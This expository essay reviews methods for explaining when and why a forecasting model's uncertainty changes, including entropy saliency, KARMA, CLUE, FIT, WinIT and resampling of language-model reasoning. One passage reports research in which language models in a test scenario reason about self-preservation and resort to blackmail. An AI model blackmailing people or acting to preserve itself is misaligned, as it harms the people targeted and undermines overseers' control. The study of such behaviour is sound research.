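The formula and the definition can give very different results. For example, forecast entropy might fall steadily from 1 nat to 0 over nine seconds and then climb back to 1 in the tenth. The squared slope is 1/81, or 0.012, during the fall and 1 during the climb, so the formula ranks the last second far above the rest. But the entropy passes through each value between 0 and 1 twice, once slowly and once quickly. With *p_T* equal to 0.1 per second, the density of every value is 0.1 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 1, so the surprise is ln 1 = 0 throughout and, by the definition, every moment is equally salient.

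Loog and Lauze treat this condition as the main thing to prove. They aim to show that their feature map is an embedding, which rules out two locations with the same features. For image patches, they prove this under mild assumptions. Each patch is a weighted view of the entire image, centred on one location, and no image in the class they consider looks exactly the same from two different centres.

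Forecast entropy is a single number, so it is much more likely than an entire patch to take the same value twice. It could meet the condition only by rising or falling throughout the period without a pause. The first version of the method, by Raman and colleagues, requires the feature map to be continuously differentiable, which is not enough to meet the condition. Their motivating example has long flat stretches before and after the sidestep.

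A small change to the features repairs the derivation. Let the features at time *t* be the pair (*t*, *h*(*t*)) instead of the entropy alone. No two positions share a time, so no pair can occur twice. The Jacobian is a column with entries 1 and *dh*/*dt*, and the score becomes

$$S(t) = 1 + \left(\frac{dh}{dt}\right)^2 .$$

This ranks the positions exactly as the original score does, but it changes the meaning of surprise. The score now measures how thinly the window positions are spread along the graph of entropy against time. They are spread most thinly where the graph is steepest, so the score is just another measure of steepness. The squared slope remains a sensible measure of how fast certainty changed, but in general it doesn't measure how rare the forecast's entropy was.

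### Which observation, and which feature

When the observed window moves forward by one step, it gains a new time step and loses its oldest one. In the simulated conversation, moving the window from frames 108–137 to frames 109–138 adds frame 138 and drops frame 108. The lead time also shrinks by one frame, which can change the entropy by itself. The score measures the combined effect of all three changes, although it is natural to attribute it to the newest frame alone.

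The dropped step can create false peaks. Suppose the window is four steps long and the decisive observation is a brief glance at step 3 that leaves no trace in later behaviour. The glance lowers the entropy from 0.50 to −0.19, and the windows that end at steps 3 to 6 all include it. The window that ends at step 7 covers steps 4 to 7, so the model no longer has the information and the entropy returns to 0.50. The saliency curve has two peaks of 0.48, at steps 3 and 7, although nothing of interest happened at step 7.

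A sidestep is less likely to cause this problem than a nod, glance or other brief signal, because the pedestrian's later positions still show which side they chose. A second peak exactly one window length after the first, with entropy moving the other way, is a warning sign. If the model accepts inputs of different lengths, an analyst can keep the window's start fixed while its end advances, so that no observations drop out.

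Gains and losses can also cancel. If an informative observation enters the window just as an equally informative one leaves, the entropy stays the same and the score is zero. A zero score therefore does not prove that an observation was unimportant. Raman and colleagues allow for this in their principle, which says that a time step is salient if it changes the model's information about the future, but that other time steps may still be salient in some other sense.

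Redundant observations raise a related problem. Suppose a pedestrian turns their feet and then, a step later, turns their head the same way. If the turn of the feet alone makes the forecast certain, the head turn scores zero, even though it would have made the forecast equally certain had it come first. A Shapley value would share the credit between the two signals by averaging over both orders, but entropy saliency uses only the order in which they occurred. It therefore correctly identifies when the model became certain but is misleading about which signals the model can use.

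The score also covers all features of a time step together. In the simulated conversation, each time step contains five numbers per participant: four for head orientation and one for whether the person is speaking. The algorithm can identify the frame in which the forecast became certain, but it cannot separate a listener's nod from anything else in that frame, so someone has to look at the recording to decide what mattered.

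This last step reintroduces some of the subjectivity that Raman and colleagues criticise in other saliency methods as "the interpretation being in the eye of the beholder". Their algorithm usefully narrows a long recording to a few frames without subjective judgement. But a conclusion such as "the glance away from the group made the forecast certain" depends on a person who noticed the glance and ruled out everything else that happened at the time.

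### Does the measure need a theory of perception?

Raman and colleagues began with human vision partly because they wanted a definition of saliency that did not depend on an error metric chosen for a particular task. Preattentive saliency concerns what the brain finds informative before conscious thought begins, so they regard it as more objective. They also argue that people dislike uncertainty and try to reduce it, as the two pedestrians do when each watches for the other to commit.

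The definition has support within vision research. In *On an elementary definition of visual saliency*, Loog (2008) argued that several rival definitions from information theory and decision theory are essentially the same measure. Loog and Lauze cite experiments in which this kind of saliency correlated well with people's recorded eye movements.

This evidence comes from people looking at pictures, and it gives some reason to believe that rare image features attract attention. Visual attention plays no part in a model's forecast, so the experiments give no reason to believe that the squared slope of entropy identifies the observations that matter to that forecast.

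A deeper problem is that the formula works for any feature. In his 2008 abstract, Loog concluded that saliency depends on the features used to probe a scene, not on the scene's statistics. Likewise, if a forecast analyst chose the predicted mean as the feature, the same derivation would give the squared rate of change of the mean. When a forecast moves from "20 degrees, give or take 2" to "30 degrees, give or take 2" in one step, the entropy version scores 0 and the mean version scores 100. The theory of perception gives no basis for choosing between them. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right feature for a given field is difficult.

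The claim that saliency is independent of any task is also weaker for forecasts than for images. The expert chooses the future window, the length of the observed window and how far back to look, and different choices can produce different peaks. This is hardly a fault, since an explanation should answer the question asked, but it means the curve does not show what is salient regardless of purpose.

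A simpler argument for the measure is that entropy measures a model's uncertainty about a particular future, so someone who wants to know when the model became certain about that future should examine the moments when entropy changed most. This argument needs no assumptions about vision, and it holds even if entropy returns to earlier values. The measure also keeps its practical advantages over explanations of error.

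Without the link to perception, there is also no reason to square the change, so an analyst can plot the signed difference *h_j* − *h*_{*j*−1} instead. In the pedestrian example, this difference is −0.69 nats at step 3 and zero at the steps on either side. It has a meaningful unit, its negative sign shows that the forecast became more certain, and the differences over any series of steps add up to the total change in entropy.

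## Which alternative histories the model is shown

A difference in entropy depends on which history serves as the comparison. In the earlier example, the forecast entropy is −0.19 nats once a pedestrian has veered right, which is 0.69 nats lower than when the pedestrian was still walking straight. If the pedestrian had veered left, the forecast would have been just as certain, so the difference from that history is zero. Veering right therefore appears to reduce the uncertainty in the first comparison but not in the second.

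An analyst can take the alternative history from elsewhere in the same record, fill part of the observed window with values from other records, set a single past value, or search for a similar history that would make the model certain.

### What "counterfactual" means here

Researchers call such comparisons counterfactual. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two meanings of the word in machine learning. In causal inference, the analyst makes assumptions about how variables influence one another, so setting one variable also changes those that depend on it. In explainable AI, a counterfactual is usually a changed input that yields a different output, with no assumptions about causes. The second meaning applies here, because the comparison is with what the same trained model would have forecast from a different history.

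The two meanings can lead to different conclusions. A low barometer reading may make a model's forecast of rain much more certain, and a higher reading in its input would make the forecast less certain. Moving the barometer's needle by hand would change the forecast in the same way but would not change the weather.

Raman and colleagues make this explicit with causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Arrows run to the forecast's information from the model, the observed window and the future window. The model depends on its training data and on chance during training, while the analyst chooses the windows. Once the model is trained and the windows are fixed, nothing else affects the forecast's information, so the analyst can change the observed window and see the effect. The graphs have no arrow from one person's behaviour to another's, so they can't show whether turning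 towards a speaker causes a change of turn. They apply whether or not the model is right about conversations.

Raman and colleagues take their account of explanation from Miller (2017), *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which sorts questions by the reasoning needed to answer them. "What" questions require associative reasoning, which means inferring unobserved events from observed ones. "How" questions require interventionist reasoning, which means simulating a change in the situation to see if the event still happens. "Why" questions require counterfactual reasoning, which means simulating alternative causes. Raman and colleagues class attention weights as associative because they come from a single observed window, and their own method as counterfactual because it compares the forecasts from several windows.

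That last label is debatable because Miller counts what-if questions as "how" questions, and Raman and colleagues phrase theirs as a what-if question. They ask whether the information in the forecast would change if the model had observed a different window. Under either label, the answer concerns the model's certainty and does not explain what makes pedestrians step aside.

### Other windows from the same record

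The sliding-window algorithm compares windows from one recording, so every movement in them really happened. Raman and colleagues consider this a major advantage when showing the results to domain experts. The drawback is that an analyst can't change one feature, such as the pedestrian's gaze, while keeping everything else the same.

The shrinking lead time can also produce a misleading curve by itself, as a random walk shows. Suppose a quantity changes at each step by an independent Gaussian amount with mean 0 and variance σ². From *L* steps away, the correct forecast is a Gaussian centred on the latest value with variance *L*σ², so its entropy is

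$$h(L) = \tfrac12 \ln\left(2\pi e\,\sigma^2 L\right).$$

Moving one step closer lowers the entropy by

$$h(L) - h(L-1) = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{L}{L-1}.$$

Neither the observed values nor σ appears in this expression.

| Lead time | Fall in entropy (nats) | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 steps to 9 | 0.053 | 0.0028 |
| From 5 steps to 4 | 0.112 | 0.012 |
| From 3 steps to 2 | 0.203 | 0.041 |
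| From 2 steps to 1 | 0.347 | 0.120 |

Entropy saliency is 43 times higher in the last row than in the first, although nothing unusual happened in either. Entropy does fall, because a later observation reveals more about the outcome, but it would have fallen by the same amount whatever the model had observed. The fall therefore can't explain what was special about this record.

The effect can be more extreme in series that return to an average level. If half of any deviation persists to the next step, entropy falls by 0.112 nats going from two steps ahead to one, but by only about 0.0000014 nats going from ten to nine. The saliency curve is then almost flat until just before the future window.

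Raman and colleagues validated their method on a simulated conversation, which could not reveal this problem when they assumed perfect forecasts. The possible futures were the same at every lead time until a listener nodded, so only the nod changed the entropy. Their vehicle test is more vulnerable to it because the lead time fell to a single step, with a look-back period covering steps 6 to 13 and a future window covering steps 14 to 19.

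One correction is to subtract the average entropy at the same lead time:

$$e_t = h_t - \bar h(L_t),$$

where *h_t* is the forecast entropy at time *t*, *L_t* is the lead time, and the bar denotes an average over many records. For the random walk, *e_t* is always zero. In the terms used earlier, this is the forecast entropy minus the global conditional entropy at that lead time. Watson and colleagues divide the same kind of difference among inputs in one of their Shapley calculations.

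Suppose that entropy usually falls as it does in a random walk, but in one record it falls by 0.30 nats as the forecast horizon shortens from five steps to four, and by 0.34 nats as it shortens from two to one. The raw score ranks the second change higher (0.116 against 0.090). After the correction, the earlier observation is the unusual one, because its fall exceeds the usual amount by 0.188 nats, while the later fall differs from the usual amount by only 0.007.

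The correction can also remove a real signal. If pedestrians always commit to a side exactly one second before they pass, the average entropy falls at that moment too, and subtracting the average removes the sidestep's signal. The same could happen if an analyst averages only over records chosen because they contain the event being studied. Plotting both the raw and corrected curves is therefore useful. A peak in the raw curve alone marks something that usually happens at that lead time, while a peak in the corrected curve marks something particular to the record.

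### Values taken from other records

Some attribution tools fill part of the window with values from a background sample, which is a set of other records. This avoids the lead-time problem because the window doesn't move. The analyst can also change one feature and leave the others alone.

However, the resulting history may be impossible. For example, a camera might record a pedestrian's position ten times a second. If the tool replaces one position with a value from another recording, two metres to the side, the pedestrian appears to move sideways at 20 metres per second and return just as fast. Raman and colleagues warn of such glitches and call an input stitched together from several records a "Frankenstein Monster".

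The training data probably contains no such jump, so the model's entropy there depends on how the model extrapolates. If the entropy rises, the analyst can't tell whether the model has lost useful information or is reacting to the jump.

A background sample from a similar situation helps. When Raman and colleagues ran two Shapley-based tools for comparison, they drew the replacement values from the same look-back period as the window. But even within one recording, positions at two moments can be metres apart. FIT, a method covered in the next section, uses a generative model to replace the missing values with plausible ones.

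### Setting one past value

A method from June 2026 makes the changes in a simplified copy of the model. Tunyi (2026), in *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations*, calls it KARMA. A K-order Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on the last *K* states, and KARMA approximates a trained forecasting model with such a chain:

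1. Sort the values of each variable into two to five bins, such as low, medium and high.
2. Find out how many recent steps the model needs. KARMA replaces everything older than *K* steps with a fixed baseline and measures how much the forecasts change on average. It chooses the smallest *K* for which this change stays below a tolerance.
3. For each binned history of *K* steps, estimate how often the model's forecast falls into each bin.
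4. Move one past value to a different bin and compare the two distributions of forecasts.

KARMA chose *K* = 4 for one model of air pollution in Beijing, although the model received 24 steps. Tunyi concludes that a model is provably insensitive to anything older than *K* steps, but a small average change can't establish that. If one forecast in ten changed by 0.4 and the others not at all, the average change would be 0.04, within the tolerance of 0.049 used for Beijing.

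The comparison in the last step gives the average interventional effect. For a chosen variable, lag and bin, this is the distance between the original distribution and the altered one, averaged over histories, weighted by how common they are. Suppose pollution can be only high or low, so the distance is the difference in the probability of high pollution. If that probability is 50% after medium wind, 90% after light wind and 10% after strong wind, then changing medium wind to either light or strong wind has an effect of 0.4.

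KARMA ranks variables with a second score, which averages the forecasts over all the bins before comparing them with the original. This can hide an input's influence. The average of 50%, 90% and 10% is 50%, so the score for the medium-wind history is zero, even though wind strongly affects the forecast. If all three winds are equally common, the second score is 0.27 overall, while the interventional effect averaged over the bins is 0.36. The two are guaranteed to be equal only when there are two bins, but Tunyi treats them as equal.

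KARMA also reports an entropy for each history, which Tunyi describes as the model's aleatoric uncertainty. If the model returns a single value, this entropy comes from the binning and is not forecast entropy. Suppose 21 and 24 degrees both count as warm, the boundary between warm and hot is 25, and the model forecasts 24 degrees from 21 and 27 from 24. The history "warm" then leads to a warm forecast in one case and a hot one in the other, so its entropy is 0.693 nats if both windows are equally common, even though each forecast is a single value. The entropy would disappear if the bins were fine enough and the history included the whole window.

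As a safeguard that background samples lack, the method counts how many of the model's forecasts support each history and warns when there are few. An estimated probability of 50% has a standard error of 25 percentage points with four forecasts and 5 points with 100. These warnings are likely to matter often. The Beijing example, with 11 variables, three bins each and four steps, has about 10²¹ possible histories, so changing one value can easily lead to a history that never occurred.

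KARMA recovered every true link between variables in four of five synthetic systems, and about 10 of the 14 in the largest. These tests assessed which variables influence the forecast, but not the entropies.

### Searching for a history that would make the model certain

Antorán and colleagues reverse the procedure with CLUE, the search mentioned earlier for a similar but less uncertain input. CLUE (short for Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations) minimises

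$$\mathcal H(y \mid x) + d(x, x_0),$$

where *x*₀ is the original input, *x* is the altered one and *d* measures the distance between them. The uncertainty 𝓗 is the entropy for a classifier and the standard deviation for a model that predicts a quantity.

Searching over all possible inputs tends to produce noise that happens to make the model certain. CLUE therefore searches among inputs that can be generated by a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and can turn such codes back into realistic inputs. CLUE starts with the code of the original input and adjusts it by gradient descent for at most 35 rounds. For an ambiguous handwritten digit, this produced a similar digit with a clearer lower part, and the difference between the two images served as the explanation.

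Antorán and colleagues tested whether such examples help people anticipate a model's uncertainty. Each participant saw one input on which the model was uncertain and one on which it was certain, and judged whether the model would be certain about a third. The inputs described law students or criminal defendants. Ten machine-learning graduate students answered 18 questions for each way of choosing the certain example.

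| Source of the certain example | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| Real record matched by a person | 62.2% |
| Real record chosen at random | 61.7% |
| One step along the gradient | 52.8% |

The generated examples performed better than real ones, which is evidence against always preferring real histories. But these records had no time dimension, so the result may not apply to movements or weather, where realistic sequences are harder to generate.

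The quality of CLUE's explanations depends on its autoencoder. When Antorán and colleagues used a weak one, merely compressing and rebuilding an uncertain image lowered the model's entropy. The explanations then highlighted details that the autoencoder couldn't reproduce, whether or not those details had made the model uncertain.

There may also be several good answers. While the two pedestrians walk straight ahead, a step to the left and a step to the right are equally small changes, and either would make the forecast certain. Someone who saw only the step to the right might think that only a step in that direction would work. Antorán and colleagues suggest repeating the search from different starting points. *δ-CLUE* (2021) does this more systematically, returning a varied set of answers close to the original input. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty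 Estimates* (2021) restricts the search to a ball of radius δ around the original code, and criticises how much computation CLUE needs.

Similar searches exist for forecasts, but they aim for a desired value instead of certainty. *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (Kinjo, 2025) changes recent values of outside influences, such as advertising, until predicted sales approach a target. Its objective has the same form as CLUE's, with the squared distance from the target in place of the uncertainty. Replacing that distance with forecast entropy would give a version of CLUE for time series. The analyst could also change only the variables that someone can control, as Kinjo does, to show what might have been done to make the forecast more certain.

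Each alternative history would still have to be plausible as a sequence. Zuin and Veloso (2026), in *Navigating Time's Possibilities*, point out that treating each time step as a separate feature breaks the dependence between steps. They instead train models to predict a range of plausible next values for each variable, and search only paths built from those predictions. They applied this to future pressure in a food company's vacuum system, but the same idea could limit a search over past values.

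### Histories that a language model writes itself

For a language model, the history is the text so far, and the forecast is often about the model's final answer. The model has usually written most of the history itself, so researchers can create alternatives by returning to an earlier point and having the model continue from there again. This procedure, called resampling, avoids impossible histories because the model could have written each alternative.

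In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for forking tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and it is a forking token if choosing another likely token in its place would have led to a very different outcome. They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write an answer. At each position, they took every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers, which they combined into a distribution weighted by probability. They then searched for abrupt changes in that distribution along the text.

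One question required the model to name an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the 34th token, where the model wrote the name Mia Sara, who was born on another date. That mistake made the model almost certain of the wrong answer, with nearly all continuations from that point naming Sara.

Such changes occurred in 63% of problems about joining the last letters of names, 43% of questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and none of the coin-flip problems. These percentages are rough because each task had only 30 questions. The study measured how far the distribution of answers moved from its starting point, so a switch from one certain answer to another would count as a change even though the entropy stayed the same.

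In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied whole sentences in 20 solutions that a reasoning model, which writes out its working before answering, wrote for difficult mathematics problems. They measured a sentence's importance by the KL divergence between two distributions of answers, and tried two kinds of comparison.

The choice of alternative history changed which sentences looked important. In the first experiment, they interrupted the model before and after each sentence and made it answer at once, 100 times in each case. Calculations changed the answers most. In the second, they let the model finish its reasoning 100 times with the sentence and 100 times from just before it, and kept only the replacement sentences that differed in meaning from the original. Planning and backtracking sentences mattered most in this experiment, probably because a plan commits the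 model to certain calculations. If one sentence of a calculation is missing, the model can do the same step later, unless it has to answer immediately.

A version of the lead-time problem arises here too. The answer is certain once the model has written it, so any uncertainty at the start must disappear along the way. Bogdan and colleagues left out sentences after the point where more than 98% of continuations agreed, which removes the end of the text but not the general decline in uncertainty before it.

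A model may also write a sentence's content again after researchers remove it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until the content stopped reappearing, then compared the outcomes with and without it. They used a test scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence barely changed the outcome (a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. Part of their measured effect may come from selection, because the continuations in which the plan never returns may be the ones in which the model had already settled on something else.

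The same study found that inserting a handwritten sentence discouraging blackmail usually had little effect on the final decision, and the models often ignored or overwrote it. A resampled sentence with a similar meaning, which the model had produced in context, sometimes eliminated blackmail entirely. Handwritten edits therefore have the same problem as impossible movements in a pedestrian's path, because the model may be reacting more to the edit than to the idea it expresses.

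Resampling takes many tokens, about a million per question in the 2024 analysis of GPT-3.5, and its estimates are noisy. With 30 continuations, the estimated probability of an answer that the model gives half the time has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so neighbouring positions can look different by chance. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the variation was real, using two small open models and 100 multiple-choice questions. With hundreds of continuations per position, the curves became smooth except at a few sharp forks, which showed that most of the small jumps had been sampling noise.

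They then developed a statistical method that finds the likely forks first and averages the estimates at neighbouring positions between them. This made 30 continuations about as accurate as 100. The gain came mostly from the stable stretches. Around the largest forks, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones.

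## Change in entropy compared with change in the whole forecast

Once an analyst has chosen an alternative history, they have two forecasts and must decide how to compare them. An observation can move a forecast a long way without making it more certain. The change in entropy misses such a move, but the KL divergence picks it up. For two Gaussian forecasts, the KL divergence of the new one from the old one is

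$$D(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old}) = \tfrac12\left[\ln\frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2} + \frac{(\mu_{\text{new}}-\mu_{\text{old}})^2}{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2} - 1\right],$$

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation.

| Change in the forecast | Change in entropy (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean moves from 0 to 3, standard deviation stays at 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
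| Standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5, mean stays the same | −0.693 | 0.318 |
| Standard deviation rises from 1 to 2, mean stays the same | +0.693 | 0.807 |
| One of two equal, well-separated peaks disappears | −0.693 | 0.693 |

The KL divergence is positive whether a forecast narrows or widens, so it can't show which happened. In the last row, where the pedestrian commits to a side, the two measures are equal in size. If the pedestrian then switched sides, the entropy would stay the same, but the KL divergence would reach 50 nats with peaks two metres apart and a standard deviation of 0.2 metres.

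### FIT: which new measurement moved the forecast

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, built an explanation method on the KL divergence. Their method, FIT (Feature Importance in Time), is for models that update a forecast as new data arrive, such as a hospital model that revises a patient's risk of death every hour. Several measurements arrive at once, and FIT scores how far each one accounts for the revision:

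1. Run the model on the record up to the previous step, then again with the new step included. The KL divergence between the two forecasts is the total shift.
2. Train a generator, a separate network that predicts the next step's measurements from the past. FIT's generator outputs a joint Gaussian distribution, so it captures correlations between measurements.
3. Keep the real new value of the feature to be scored, and draw values for all the other features from the generator, given the past and the value kept.
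4. Run the model on many such completed records and average its forecasts. The result is a partial forecast, which uses only one of the new measurements.
5. Subtract the shift that the partial forecast leaves unexplained from the total shift.

In symbols, the score of feature *S* at time *t* is

$$I(S,t) = D(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1}) - D(p_t\,\|\,p_{S,t}),$$

where *p_t* is the full forecast, *p*_{*t*−1} the previous one and *p*_{*S*,*t*} the partial one.

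Suppose a patient's forecast risk rises from 10% to 40%, a total shift of 0.311 nats. With only the new blood pressure reading, the forecast would have been 30%, which leaves 0.023 nats unexplained, so blood pressure scores 0.289. With only the new heart rate, the forecast would have been 5%, which is further from 40% than the old forecast was, so heart rate scores −0.245.

Tonekaboni and colleagues also write the score as a difference of two cross-entropies, which simplifies to

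$$I(S,t) = \sum_y p_t(y)\,\ln\frac{p_{S,t}(y)}{p_{t-1}(y)} .$$

The entropy of the full forecast appears in both KL terms and cancels. FIT therefore measures how well one observation reproduces the new forecast, regardless of how certain that forecast is. If a patient's risk jumps from 10% to 90%, the forecast entropy stays at 0.325 nats, but the KL divergence that FIT is used to explain is 1.758 nats.

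The first KL term is meant to correct for shifts over time, but it has two weaknesses. One appears when the effects of observations cancel out. Suppose a drop in blood oxygen alone would raise the risk from 10% to 40%, but improved blood pressure brings it back to 10%. The total shift is zero, so no feature can score above zero, and blood oxygen scores −0.226 despite its strong influence.

The other problem appears when the forecast changes only because time has passed. Suppose the model raises the risk from 10% to 20% after another hour in intensive care, whatever the measurements show. Every partial forecast is then also 20%, which matches the full forecast, so every feature receives the full score of 0.044 nats, even those the model ignores. This can happen because FIT compares the model's outputs at successive steps, which may concern different outcomes, such as the patient's state an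 hour ago and now. Entropy saliency avoids this problem by fixing the future window.

In the original tests, FIT did best where the timing of a change was hard to find. One synthetic dataset switched between hidden states, and each state made a different feature relevant. Tonekaboni and colleagues measured the chance that an important observation ranked above an unimportant one. It was 80% for FIT and at most 57% for the other methods, compared with 50% for guessing. On a second dataset of this kind, FIT reached 72% and the next best method 59%. On an easier task, where a single spike set the outcome, nearly every method found the spike. A simpler method that replaces values with draws from the rest of the data had higher precision than FIT on this task.

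The result depends heavily on the generator. The 72% fell to 53% when Tonekaboni and colleagues replaced the generator with a rule that repeats each feature's last value, and to 48% when they used average values instead.

They also tested FIT on records of intensive care patients from a Boston hospital. Nobody knows the true importance of each measurement in these records, so they removed the 50 highest-scoring measurements per patient and recorded how much worse the model became at ranking patients by risk of death. Its AUROC, a ranking score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell by 0.133 after removing the measurements FIT scored highest and by 0.095 after removing those chosen by the next best method. This test used only patients whose condition changed markedly, which suits a method that scores changes. When the model predicted treatments instead of deaths, several methods did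 at least as well as FIT.

### WinIT: observations with a delayed effect

FIT relates an observation only to the change in the forecast at the same step, so it misses delayed effects. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) tested this by changing the spike task so that the outcome switched two steps after the spike. FIT's average precision in finding the spike fell from 0.803 to 0.002, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

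Their own method, WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time), scores the effect of an observation on several later forecasts. To find how much feature *S* at step *a* influenced the forecast at step *b*, it removes the feature twice: once from *a* to *b*, and once from *a* + 1 to *b*. As in FIT, a generator fills the gaps with plausible values. If *i*(*a*, *b*) is the change in the forecast when the feature is missing from *a* to *b*, the importance is

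$$I(S,a,b) = i(a,b) - i(a+1,b).$$

WinIT then averages this over the forecasts in a window that starts at *a*, ten steps long in the main tests.

Suppose a model gives an event a 90% chance at step 5. The chance would be 20% without the feature's values from step 3 onwards and 85% without those from step 4 onwards. The removals change the forecast by 70 and 5 percentage points, so the value at step 3 gets credit for 65. Summing these differences over a stretch of steps gives the effect of removing the whole stretch. But this order of removal gives early observations more credit. If steps 3 and 4 carry the same information, removing step 4 alone changes little, and step 3 gets nearly all the credit.

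On the delayed spike task, WinIT's average precision was 0.996. On the hospital data, removing the 50 top-ranked measurements lowered the model's AUROC by 0.099 for WinIT, 0.082 for Dynamask and 0.073 for FIT. Dynamask learns a mask over the input, much as series saliency does. Leung and colleagues tried three ways of removing measurements, and WinIT ranked first under all three, though the order of the other methods changed. On the task with hidden states, Dynamask scored slightly higher than WinIT (0.278 against 0.260), but its score dropped to 0.038 under a different way of calculating precision, because Dynamask gives many observations the same importance.

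WinIT can measure the change in a forecast with either the KL divergence or the plain difference in probabilities. Leung and colleagues chose the plain difference, which gave an AUROC drop of 0.076 against 0.072 for KL in one comparison. The standard deviations were 0.006 to 0.007, so the gap between the two may be due to chance. WinIT's improvement over FIT came from using later forecasts, and the choice of distance mattered little.

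These tests, from 2020 and 2021, used classifiers with small recurrent networks. They provide evidence of how well the two methods find the observations that change a forecast, but neither method measures whether the forecast became more certain.

### Equal on average

When an observation changes a forecast, the fall in entropy and the KL divergence between the old and new forecasts can differ, but their averages over all possible observations are equal. Both averages equal the mutual information, which is the amount that one variable reveals about another on average. Bezzi sets out both results in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*.

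The friend with two coins provides a check, starting from the entropy of 0.568 nats before the friend speaks.

| The friend says | Fall in entropy (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| "Fair" | −0.125 | 0.137 |
| "Biased" | 0.512 | 0.249 |
| Average | 0.193 | 0.193 |

The KL divergence is positive even for "fair", because the forecast did change, and it can never be negative.

An identity explains why the averages agree. With *q* for the old forecast and *p* for the new one,

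$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \bigl[h(q)-h(p)\bigr] + \Bigl[-\!\int p(y)\ln q(y)\,dy - h(q)\Bigr].$$

The first bracket is the fall in entropy. The second is the average surprise of outcomes under the old forecast, weighted by the new forecast's probabilities, minus the same average weighted by the old forecast's probabilities. It is positive when an observation shifts probability toward outcomes that had seemed unlikely, and negative when the shift is toward outcomes that had seemed likely. It averages zero across all possible observations if the new forecasts, weighted by how likely each observation was, average to the old one.

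For a Gaussian example, take an outcome with mean 0 and variance 1, and an observation that always halves the variance and moves the mean to some value *m*. Entropy falls by 0.347 nats every time. The KL divergence is

$$0.347 + \frac{m^2 - 0.5}{2},$$

which is 0.097 nats if the mean stays at 0 and 1.222 if it moves to 1.5. The values of *m* have a variance of 0.5, so the last term averages zero. Entropy rates all these observations equally, while the KL divergence ranks them by how unexpected their message was.

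A trained model may not satisfy the condition. Its forecast might swing between a mean of 0 and a mean of 3 at every step, always with a variance of 1. The KL divergence then averages 4.5 nats per step, while the change in entropy averages 0. A model could not do this for long if its successive forecasts of the same outcome were consistent. A large gap between the two averages therefore suggests that the model overreacts to new data, or that its successive forecasts concern different outcomes.

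An informative observation can raise entropy, so a rise is not a sign of a fault. For example, if a test result raises the probability of a disease from 1% to 50%, the entropy rises from 0.056 to 0.693 nats, even though the result is highly informative (a KL divergence of 1.614 nats). *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task on best-encoded stimulus for neurons with unimodal or monotonic tuning curves* describes the same effect in models of neurons. Early evidence of a rare stimulus increases uncertainty, but it also makes the estimate more accurate because the true stimulus becomes more probable.

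### Adding up over successive observations

Neuroscientists faced the choice between these measures when they asked how much a single response of a neuron reveals about what an animal sees. DeWeese and Meister (1999), in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, showed that under the commonly used definition, the information from successive observations does not add up to the total, and they proposed an alternative. Bezzi explains that the common definition was the KL divergence and the alternative was the fall in entropy. DeWeese and Meister proved that, among measures that average to mutual information, only the fall in entropy adds up in this way and only the KL divergence is never negative.

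Signed entropy changes over successive steps always add up to the total change, but KL divergences may not. Suppose a forecast's mean moves from 0 to 1, then to 2, then to 3, with the variance fixed at 1. Each move has a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, so the three sum to 1.5 nats, but the divergence between the last forecast and the first is 4.5 nats. If the mean instead moves from 0 to 3 and back again, the two divergences sum to 9 nats, although the forecast ends where it began.

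An analyst can therefore use entropy changes as they are to divide a total among the steps of an observed window. Doing the same with the KL divergence requires an extra rule for sharing the credit, as in the KL-based Shapley calculations in the next sections. The KL divergence does add up over parts of the outcome, such as successive future steps, if each later step is compared conditional on the earlier ones.

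Researchers have disagreed about whether non-negativity or additivity matters more. In *The amount of information that y gives about X*, Blachman (1968) found that no measure for a single observation has all the desirable properties of mutual information. He considered the non-negative measure more useful, whereas DeWeese and Meister call additivity "a highly desirable property". *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010), which splits information among several sources, uses the non-negative KL form.

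Bezzi gives an example in which the two measures disagree. A rat runs along a track divided into six places. A cell in its brain fires about 20 times a second in one of them, with some variation, and is silent in the other five. The place where the cell fires is by far the most informative about its activity when measured by KL divergence, but the least informative when measured by the fall in entropy, because the firing rate varies there and is perfectly predictable everywhere else. The entropy ranking correctly shows where the cell's activity is easiest to predict, but not where the cell does something special.

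### Changing the scale of the outcome

Many quantities, such as sales or pollution levels, are easier to model as logarithms, so an analyst often has to choose a scale for measuring uncertainty. The KL divergence doesn't depend on this choice, because any smooth one-to-one change of scale multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point, and the factor cancels in the ratio *p*/*q*.

Entropy contains a single density, so nothing cancels. For a positive quantity *Y*,

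$$h(Y) = h(\ln Y) + \mathbb{E}[\ln Y],$$

where the last term is the mean of ln *Y*. If the forecast of ln *Y* moves from mean 0 to mean 3 with its variance fixed at 1, the entropy of ln *Y* does not change, but the entropy of *Y* rises by 3 nats. The KL divergence is 4.5 nats on both scales.

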